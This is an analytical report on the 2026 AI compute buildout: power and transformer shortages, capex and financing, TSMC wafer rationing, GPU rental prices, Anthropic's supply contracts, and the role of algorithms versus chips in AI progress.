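In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips in storage because it had too few powered buildings to plug them into. In 2026 Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote of the whole industry that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them" (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*).

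A large data centre usually needs a new grid connection and sometimes new transmission lines, which can take years (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). It also needs transformers, which change the voltage. According to Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley in June put the average wait at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a generator to the grid. Before the pandemic, the usual wait was 12–16 weeks. Gas turbines are scarce too. Elon Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the wait for blades for one turbine stretched beyond 2030.

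Since 2000 the power supplied to US data centres has grown an average of 19% a year, while grid capacity has grown 2%, according to figures from the insurance broker Howden in Arshad (2026), *A 'mismatch in timing'*. The problem is smaller than this comparison makes it look, because data centres took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. At that size, 19% growth takes up about another 1% of grid capacity a year, half of what the grid adds. But AI data centres are growing much faster than average (OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025), and they cluster in a few places.

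Local opposition adds to the delays. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In June, legislatures in 14 states were considering some form of moratorium. One reason for the opposition is the effect on electricity bills. Researchers at Cornell University found that data centres on four US grids paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025.

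Many projects are already late. The research firm Currence, cited by Bryant, found that developers had not started building half of the large data centres announced for 2026. Companies that have never built a data centre are responsible for almost half of the planned US capacity. Experienced companies face delays too. Oracle's 1.3-gigawatt site in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028 or spring 2029 because regulators restarted their review of its transmission line, according to Li in *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* ("'Tail risk' for custom chips, memory and optical modules").

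### Can builders avoid the grid?

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis thinks the United States can solve its power problem, because generators have much simpler supply chains than chips. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but data centres can also run on converted aircraft engines, ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. His firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment, which together have hundreds of gigawatts of data-centre orders. He expects that by the end of the decade, about half of new data-centre capacity will run on power generated on site.

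This costs more, but AI companies can afford it. Efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt, and Patel says buyers could pay $3,500. Suppose a gigawatt of servers needs 1.5 gigawatts of generators, to cover cooling, losses and maintenance:

Extra cost = 1.5 million kilowatts × ($3,500 − $1,500) = $3 billion

That is 6% of the roughly $50 billion that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs. A gigawatt of idle servers costs its owner about $600 million a month, so the more expensive generators pay for themselves if they get the site running five months sooner.

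The grid may also have more spare capacity than the queues suggest. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the US has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it where data centres need it. Utilities build for the hottest few hours of the year, so part of the system is idle the rest of the time. Patel estimates that adding enough batteries and standby plants to cover those peaks would free about 20% of the US grid, or 200 gigawatts, though he admits the regulations would be hard to change.

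The evidence from late 2026 that chips are the tighter limit is less clear-cut than the usual argument suggests. That argument is that a fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than one.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers put Nvidia's new Rubin systems into production | about a month |
| Colossus 2 goes from no compute to 280,000 H100e | under 8 months |
| Largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation | under 2 years |
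| Power transformer arrives after the order | about 2.5 years |
| New fab starts production | 2–3 years |
| New fab reaches full output | 3–5 years |

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) gives the figure for Rubin, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the one for the largest sites. SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 unusually fast. By contrast, Epoch AI's data on individual sites shows that Google's data centre in Fort Wayne, Indiana, had no chips running in September 2024 and still had none 18 months later.

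A company that already has a site, a gas supply and equipment on order can therefore finish long before a new fab does. One that ordered its transformers in December 2026 would get them in about May 2029, if waiting times haven't changed since June. A fab started at the same time would begin production between late 2028 and late 2029, so the two delays would be about equal, though the fab would need another year or two to reach full output.

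Workers may be harder to find than generators. The 1.2-gigawatt site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" but expects builders to reduce it by assembling whole rows of servers, with their power and cooling, in Asian factories. Li cites an estimate that the existing US workforce can install only 10–20 gigawatts of gas power a year.

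### How large is the power gap?

Morgan Stanley's estimate of a 32-gigawatt gap already subtracts likely on-site power, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). The bank expects gas turbines and engines to add about 19 gigawatts of on-site power from 2026 to 2028, and Bloom Energy's fuel cells to add another six. Patel's figure of hundreds of gigawatts of orders doesn't contradict this, since manufacturers will deliver many of them later.

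The size of the gap depends on how many chips the bank expects manufacturers to sell. If 32 gigawatts is 34% of the power needed, US data centres need about 94 gigawatts for the chips they buy in those three years and will get about 62. Morgan Stanley also expects the United States to have 55% of the world's compute, so the whole world would need:

94 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 170 gigawatts, or 57 a year

The chips sold in 2025 needed a little under 20 gigawatts of power, and Enverus's forecast implies only 50–62 gigawatts for those made in 2030. Morgan Stanley is therefore assuming that chipmakers will average that level from 2026 to 2028. If chipmakers sell a third fewer chips than the bank expects, the power gap disappears and chips remain the limit.

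Buyers can also get more compute from the power they already have. Bryant reports that the research firm BloombergNEF suggests data centres replace older chips with Nvidia's latest. A gigawatt of Rubin chips provides three to five times as much compute as a gigawatt of H100s. A power shortage would therefore make old chips lose value sooner, while buyers kept ordering the most efficient new ones.

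### How the hyperscalers pay

Epoch AI expects AI capex to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Capex now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profit. In the United States, investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking rose from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

Free cash flow is the cash a company's business generates, minus its capex. In June Epoch AI calculated that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would fall to zero around the third quarter of 2026. Their capex was growing by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by 23%. Oracle was already spending more than it took in. Amazon's free cash flow had dropped to $1.2 billion over 12 months, from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). On Epoch AI's trend lines, Alphabet would run out of free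 cash flow in early 2027 and Meta later that year. These dates extend past trends and are not full forecasts.

All five companies were still profitable in the summer, partly because depreciation lags behind capex. They can also raise outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon and Nvidia sold bonds, according to The Decoder. FactSet (2026) also lists large leases as a source of financing.

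AI developers have much less cash of their own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how investors came to lend nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the lending pays for Google TPUs. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Google similarly backs $15.2 billion of loans for the data centres.

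Lenders charge more for the riskier debt. Most of the debt that Broadcom supports carries 5.75% interest, while the unsupported part, which is also repaid last, carries 8.5%. On a five-year loan with equal payments, the higher rate raises each payment by about 8%. Borrowing without a guarantee is therefore affordable, as long as somebody will lend. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

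That conclusion best fits companies with rich partners. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in an article introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three AI cloud companies that must finance expensive chips without a hyperscaler's profits. In September CoreWeave sold data-centre bonds paying 9.25%, 2.7 percentage points more than comparable debt, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn.

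Power delays can also cause financial trouble. Anthropic has a $44.6 billion contract with the cloud start-up Nscale, but may be able to cancel it without penalty if Nscale delivers late. Late delivery of electrical transformers could therefore hurt Nscale's lenders, as could weak demand for AI.

### What fourfold growth would cost

For the compute added each year to keep growing fourfold annually, spending has to grow about 2.7-fold a year if performance per dollar keeps improving by roughly 50% a year, or 3.1-fold if it improves by only 30%. The table starts from AI capex of $1 trillion in 2027 and compares the resulting spending, in trillions of dollars, with analysts' consensus for hyperscaler capex, as compiled by Vanguard.

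| Year | Needed if chips improve 50% a year | Needed if chips improve 30% a year | Consensus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2028 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 2029 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| 2030 | 19 | 29 | 1.2 |

World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, so AI would take 16–25% of it by 2030. No industry could raise that much unless AI had already made the world economy far larger. Even growth of 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace, would require $4.6–7.1 trillion in 2030, or 4–6% of current world output.

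If AI gets 30% of EUV capacity, chipmakers could supply about 60 gigawatts in 2030, which would cost $3 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. The consensus forecast is for $1.2 trillion of spending, enough for only 24 gigawatts. To buy all 60 gigawatts, AI capex would have to grow by about 44% a year after 2027. Chips would run short before money only if capex grew faster than that. Recent growth has been well above 44%.

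### How a fall in demand would reach chipmakers

Chip orders can fall even while AI use grows, because buyers only need enough new chips to cover the growth. Suppose cloud companies start a year with 20 million chips and buy 30 million more, for a total of 50 million. They expect demand to grow 2.5-fold again the next year, which would require another 75 million. If demand grows by only 50%, they need 25 million, so chip sales fall by 17% even though AI use has risen. If the companies also have 10 million spare chips in storage, they buy just 15 million, half as many as the year before.

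The chip designer, meanwhile, may have ordered parts for 75 million chips. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November 2026, about 14 months of revenue at the latest quarter's rate (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If electricity or money ran short first, Nvidia would have to honour those commitments, renegotiate them or pay for parts it couldn't use. TSMC and the memory makers would lose later orders, and with their fabs half empty, they would have little reason to buy more tools from ASML.

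Morgan Stanley thinks delays in power supply could have a similar but smaller effect. It expects makers of memory, optical parts and power-management chips to suffer first, because customers would use up their inventory before ordering more. Nvidia and Broadcom are better protected, since they know more about where their chips will go.

A downturn is more dangerous for suppliers that have given guarantees. Nvidia has guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to the developer SB Energy, according to Wallstreetcn. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Nvidia would have to cover the payments while probably losing chip sales. Broadcom has the same problem, because the used TPUs that back its guarantee would be worth less if demand for them fell.

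Revenue at AI companies is the best evidence against an early fall in demand. By May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times its level at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's had passed $40 billion by August. This money comes from customers rather than investors, and it makes the companies' long leases easier to pay.

But based on annual costs in Epoch AI's data-centre model, $1 trillion of capex adds about $200 billion a year in costs, more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other businesses share those costs, because the two companies used only about 18% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even so, revenue must keep multiplying to justify each new year of building, and both companies have a short record. Patel recalls that shares in Oracle and CoreWeave fell in late 2025 when investors doubted that OpenAI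 could pay for what it had ordered. The fear passed once OpenAI raised $110 billion, but investors' confidence could fall as quickly again.

### How to tell which limit binds

Each kind of shortage leaves a different pattern.

| What is short | Unused chips at cloud companies | Rental prices for chips | Powered but empty buildings | Orders for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few | High | Common | Long waits |
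| Power or buildings | Growing | High | Rare | Buyers postpone deliveries |
| Money | Few | High | Some | Weaker borrowers cancel |
| Demand for AI | Growing | Falling | Common | Buyers cancel widely |

Rental prices can rule out weak demand, but they can't distinguish a shortage of chips from a shortage of power. That requires knowing how many chips are uninstalled for lack of data center space and how much space is empty for lack of chips. Cloud companies rarely publish either number. Nvidia reports its own inventory, but that can rise before a product launch as well as when customers have nowhere to install chips.

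AI companies also had almost $350 billion of assets not yet in use in October, according to Wallstreetcn. This does not necessarily mean that chips are sitting idle. The total is only about half a year of capex for the four largest hyperscalers, and companies that take one or two years to build a data centre would have a lot of unfinished work even if everything were on schedule. Amazon says it typically buys servers only a few months before a site opens, which limits how many can sit unused.

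Most signs in late 2026 suggested that chips were running short before electricity or money. Chip rental prices were high, memory makers had sold out years ahead, and hyperscalers were installing Rubin systems twice as fast as they had installed the previous generation. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter to October was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier, and in November the company raised its growth forecast for its next financial year from 70% to about 75%. If buyers had lacked places to install their chips, they would have been asking Nvidia to slow deliveries.

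Power and construction also showed signs of trouble. Microsoft had cut its capex guidance because other companies were late in delivering capacity. In November Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 gigawatts of US data center capacity could open in 2029, a year later than planned (EconoTimes, *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*, 2026). The bank still expected the large cloud companies to keep most of their spending plans. If their chips arrive on time but the buildings are late, unused chips will start to accumulate in 2028.

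## Who gets scarce chips, and what happens to the price of computing?

TSMC gives most of its scarce capacity to customers that commit early, so a developer may have to wait even if it has the money. Developers that need compute at short notice usually rent it. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose about 38% from October 2025 to March 2026. Rents for newer chips rose again in the autumn and began to fall in November. Meanwhile, AI became cheaper per unit of work, but users faced limits on how much they could buy.

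### Why TSMC rations its wafers

A seller with too many customers can usually raise its price until some of them drop out. TSMC would have to raise its price enormously for that to work on AI companies. A 3-nanometre wafer costs about $20,000, and a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 of them by Dylan Patel's estimate:

55,000 × $20,000 = $1.1 billion

That is about 2% of the data centre's $50 billion cost. If TSMC doubled its price and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, AI buyers would pay 2% more per gigawatt, and few would cancel an order over that. Phone makers would probably leave first, and TSMC has good reason to keep them in case AI demand falls.

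TSMC instead favours customers that commit early and products with steady demand. According to Patel, it would rather supply Amazon with wafers for Graviton, a general-purpose processor, than for Trainium, an AI chip, though both use the 3-nanometre process. AMD also finds it easier to get wafers for general-purpose processors than for GPUs.

Nvidia placed non-cancellable orders well before Google or Amazon did, and it may have paid deposits too. TSMC also checked whether Nvidia could use the wafers. It asked circuit-board makers about their capacity and asked memory makers which customers had reserved their output. Nvidia had reserved much of the memory, which strengthened its case for wafers. By early 2026 it had about $90 billion of long-term supply contracts and was negotiating three-year deals for more memory.

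TSMC may be starting to use its bargaining power more aggressively. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that suppliers heard the company assert that power more openly in its October earnings call.

### How Google fell behind

Patel traces Nvidia's lead over Google in 3-nanometre wafers to a few months in 2025. Early in the third quarter, Google raised its TPU orders several times within six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic. The increase was so sudden that Google had to explain it to TSMC.

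Google's own demand then jumped after it released Gemini 3 and the image generator Nano Banana. Annualised revenue from Gemini went from almost nothing early in the year to $5 billion in the fourth quarter. By the time Google asked for still more wafers, TSMC had sold out and could not offer much more until 2027. Google had to fill some of its data centres with Nvidia GPUs because it could not get enough TPUs.

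Patel says he pieced this account together himself from data on wafer orders and data-centre projects, so the motives he gives for each company are partly guesses. Google's later behaviour does suggest that it was short of chips. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for compute from October 2026, according to Bu in *SpaceX“出租算力之谜”有了解释* ("The mystery of SpaceX's compute rentals is explained").

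### What it costs to rent a GPU

Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, or one GPU used for one hour. Customers can rent on demand, sign a contract for a few months to about three years, or take a whole cluster for four or five years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that AI developers dominate the longest deals, which often cover 24,000 GPUs or more. Most rentals last at least six months, so contract prices are a better guide to the market than advertised hourly rates.

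The table shows the middle half of prices for one-year H100 contracts, from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Customers typically pay 25% in advance.

| Period | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 |
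| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 |

GPU rental prices rose in 2026, although most analysts had expected Nvidia's Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down further. AI agents and image and video generators used up most of the spare capacity in January and February. High memory prices also held back supply. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. In May, Epoch AI put the year's increase in GPU-hour prices at about 30% and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause.

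Some price indices did not show the increase. SemiAnalysis's broader H100 index, which gives the largest clouds more weight, was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, and by February they had no on-demand H100s left to rent at those prices.

Prices were still high in the autumn. In mid-October, an index of actual deals with smaller cloud companies put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four types of Nvidia GPU by 17–21% on 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026).

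Chip rents began to fall in November. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, cites an index of deals from the data firm Ornn. By late November, rent for the B300 was 24% below its mid-October level, and rents for the H200 and B200 were 16% and 9% below their early November peaks. A B200 still cost 48% more to rent than in late August.

The same newsletter gives a market rate of $6.53 for the H200, more than twice the October figure for the H100. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so the two indices probably cover different kinds of deal. They should not be combined into a single price series.

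### Can an old chip gain value?

Patel argues that an H100 is worth more now than it was three years ago. The opposing argument is that newer chips do the same work for less money. Nvidia at least triples performance every two years but raises the price by only 50–100%, so a chip that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 should rent for $1 in 2026, once Blackwell is plentiful, and $0.70 in 2027, once Rubin is. By Patel's figures, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, so a company that bought H100s without a long contract would lose money at those prices.

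A simplified example, leaving out other costs, shows how the result changes when new chips are scarce, as Patel says they are. Suppose an H100 produces 1 million tokens an hour, which a developer sells for $4. Two years later, a more efficient model lets the same chip produce 3 million tokens an hour, and they sell for $2 per million:

Revenue per hour at first = 1 × $4 = $4

Revenue per hour two years later = 3 × $2 = $6

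Suppose also that a new chip produces 12 million tokens an hour and rents for $8 an hour, or about $0.67 per million tokens. If new chips are freely available, nobody will pay more than $2 an hour for the H100, because a new chip can produce the same 3 million tokens for $2. If new chips have sold out, a developer could pay up to $6 an hour for the H100.

Prices in early 2026 partly supported Patel's claim. Some AI developers signed two- or three-year contracts, at up to $2.40 an hour, for H100s that were already about two years old. Other customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier. But in April, typical rents on one-year contracts were still lower than in early 2023. His claim is therefore stronger for what a developer can earn from an H100 than for what its owner can charge.

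Newer chips also appear to be gaining value relative to older ones. Tunguz, an investor, notes that a B200 cost $0.28 an hour more than an H200 in November 2025, but the gap later widened to $1.80. He sees this as a sign that old chips lose value when new models need newer designs. According to SemiAnalysis research that Parekh cites, Anthropic decided in November 2026 not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

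Supply is also growing. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. More new chips would bring rents closer to the level implied by the replacement-cost argument, though an H200 should still be very profitable for its owner at $5 an hour.

### What users pay

Anthropic could not serve all its customers in early 2026. It imposed strict usage limits and moved towards charging by use, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Some subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code, had lower limits at peak hours. A service with no spare chips slows down or fails when too many people use it at once, so limits help keep it reliable. Patel said Anthropic would have to "destroy demand", meaning discourage some customers from using its services.

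Higher rents did not stop AI from getting cheaper. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% from late August to late November, while B200 rents rose by 48%. The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the chip divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. A developer that paid the higher rent and kept the same profit margin would therefore have needed:

Growth in tokens per chip = 1.48 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.9-fold

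Better software and more efficient models could explain part of that near-tripling, but three months seems too short for them to explain all of it. Anthropic may also have accepted a lower margin or sold more tokens from cheaper models. Its long contracts protected it from part of the rise in rents.

A given level of AI performance can become cheaper even as the chips that provide it become more expensive to rent. A customer's total bill may still rise, because agents use many more tokens than chatbots do.

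Expensive compute should encourage customers to use smaller models for easy work, because it widens the dollar gap between large and small models. Suppose an hour on an H100 produces 1 million tokens from a large model or 2 million from a small one. If rent rises from $2 to $3 an hour, the cost per million tokens rises from $2 to $3 for the large model and from $1 to $1.50 for the small one. The large model still costs twice as much, and the gap grows from $1 to $1.50. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that expensive compute would instead push customers towards the best models, because the relative price difference would shrink. That would be true if every model's price rose by the same number of dollars.

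### How Anthropic secured its chips

Anthropic got part of its compute by ordering early from Google. According to the podcast, Google sold Anthropic a million TPUv7s. Those chips provide about 2.3 million H100e, nearly twice the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025 and more than Google DeepMind had. Patel says the two main people on Anthropic's compute team had come from Google and negotiated the deal before Google's leaders realised how many TPUs they would need. Some people at DeepMind thought the sale was "insane", but Google's cloud business gained a very large customer.

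Anthropic leases some of its TPUs under the financing deal that Broadcom backs, and Forkast reports a preliminary plan to finance another $36 billion the same way. Anthropic has also committed to more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion.

Chips ordered for future years could not relieve the shortage in spring 2026, so Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1. Anthropic said the deal gave it more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within a month. On the day it announced the deal, the company doubled Claude Code's five-hour usage limits and stopped lowering them at peak hours.

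SpaceX could spare the chips because Colossus 1 did not suit its own training plans. Elon Musk said training had already moved to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, and Bu relayed a different explanation from Bloomberg's sources. SpaceX had tried to train models across several sites more than ten miles apart, but the connections were too slow. Colossus 1 also mixed several generations of GPU, and in a large training run the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Those problems matter much less for answering users, because each request needs only a small group of chips.

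Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes. At $2.40 per H100e an hour, roughly the market rate for an H100, that would rent:

$1.25 billion ÷ (730 hours × $2.40) ≈ 710,000 H100e

Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100 equivalents, so Colossus 2 would have to supply another 430,000. Colossus 2 had only about 270,000 at the end of 2025, though it was expanding. Anthropic therefore probably paid a premium, as Epoch AI suspected. It could afford one, because its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, just over twice the $5.6 billion it spent on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

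The rental was also less secure than the Google deal, because either company could end it on 90 days' notice. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might take the capacity back if compute became very scarce. By October the two companies had expanded the arrangement to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. They also moved the earliest date for giving notice from about August 2026 to January 2027, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

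The table compares Anthropic's main supply agreements. The minimums come from its amended IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The other terms come from the original filing, as described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment, $ billion | Ends | When Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
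| Google | at least 121.3 | July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic owes the three minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company had $70.7 billion of payments due in the year starting October 2026, including leases and other purchases, mostly for computing. Its revenue would be $46 billion a year at the second quarter's pace, so it needs to keep growing quickly.

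Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. According to Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending, the same kind of commitment its suppliers ask of it.

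### Who gains and who loses

Suppliers of the scarcest parts have gained most clearly. SK Hynix has an operating margin of 80% and TSMC has one of nearly 59%, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue has more than doubled in a year. TSMC has gained more from full fabs and growing sales than from sharp price rises.

Developers that rented early also gained. One that rented 100,000 H100s for a year in October 2025, at $1.70 an hour each, paid about $570 million less than one that rented the same number for a year in March 2026. The saving grows with the length of the contract. Long contracts also limit what cloud companies can gain, since a company that has rented out its chips for five years cannot raise the price. Patel says more than 98% of CoreWeave's compute is on contracts of over three years. Companies with shorter contracts could raise prices sooner, but they are more exposed if rents keep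 falling.

SpaceX has gained from owning chips, even though its own AI models have fewer customers. It now makes more than half its money by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Musk has warned that renting out chips may be more profitable than using them to develop new AI capabilities. High rents therefore encourage a weaker developer to rent its compute to stronger competitors.

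Smaller developers have less choice. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had sold out, and some large providers had stopped renting single servers. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rentals, so it knows the market well but also benefits when customers feel urgency. At $2.35 an hour each, 64 H100s would cost $1.3 million for a year, with about $330,000 due in advance. Small customers also paid more per chip. SpaceX charged them $15–15.50 an hour per Blackwell GPU, about 40% more than large customers paid, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* ("SpaceX reportedly cuts Blackwell rents by up to about 35%"). It removed that premium in November, when it cut the small-cluster price to $10–12.

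Academic researchers who rent GPUs with a fixed grant face a similar problem, and they can't raise prices to cover it. A $100,000 grant would have paid for about 59,000 H100 hours at the October 2025 contract price, but only 43,000 at the March 2026 price. Researchers who could use university-owned machines would have been less affected.

The shortage affects buyers of phones and computers through higher memory prices. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for the main types of phone and computer memory were on track to reach four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Even Apple has lost some of its advantage at TSMC, which earns higher margins on AI chips than on phone chips. Patel says Apple has begun talking to other chipmakers.

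## How much would a shortage of chips slow AI progress?

If the leading developers' compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, AI would probably improve 15–35% more slowly. The slowdown would be about 15% if researchers kept finding better algorithms at the same rate, and about 35% if algorithms also improved more slowly, since testing them takes chips. Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best public models in December 2026. AI systems that do AI research could make chips less important or make them the main limit on progress.

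### How much of the progress comes from algorithms?

More training compute has reliably produced better models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. Developers have relied on that result ever since.

Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic, and both now credit algorithms for much of the recent progress in AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote in December that algorithmic progress had been the main source of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. McCandlish made the same point about algorithms on X, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*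 (2026) ("AI can get stronger without piling up chips: Anthropic says algorithms are the key to Claude's progress").

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs only a small part of Anthropic's chips. About 15,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could complete it in 100 days, and Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

The statement covers most of the year's models. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it. A count of training operations leaves out the experiments that led to each model.

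An outside estimate gives algorithms a little over half of the credit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To separate compute from algorithms, the researchers compared models within three families of Meta's Llama. Models in the same family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. On average:

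Capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + quality of the algorithms

Fourfold growth in training compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 4, or about 0.23 units a year. Better algorithms add about 0.30. The total of 0.53 is close to the growth that Ho and colleagues observed. A developer that wanted to gain those 0.30 units from compute alone would need about six times as much of it:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

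Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of about six a year. The plausible range is wide, from no reduction to 50-fold, mostly because the estimated benefit of more compute differs between the Llama families. The estimate is fourfold a year using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1.

"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates means anything that gets more out of the same training compute, including better data. Developers can use one model to write training data for another, and the compute this takes isn't counted in the new model's training total. Partly for this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models that had learned directly from a stronger one. Some apparent algorithmic progress may still come from compute that developers used elsewhere.

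### Why better algorithms need chips

Kaplan's article also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow research even at a developer with enough chips for its main training runs.

Some ideas also help only in large models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models with one modern technique removed at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform equally well. Most techniques had reduced the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together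 by less than a factor of ten.

The largest gain came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which began to replace an older design called the LSTM in 2017. At a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer. At a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger models of 2023 and added two other sources of improvement:

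352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (better balance between model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as compute grows. Someone who trained only small models over the same period would have gained less than 100-fold. A chip shortage could therefore keep developers from getting the full benefit of algorithms they already have. It could also keep them from recognising good new ones, because an algorithm that helps large models may show little benefit in a small test.

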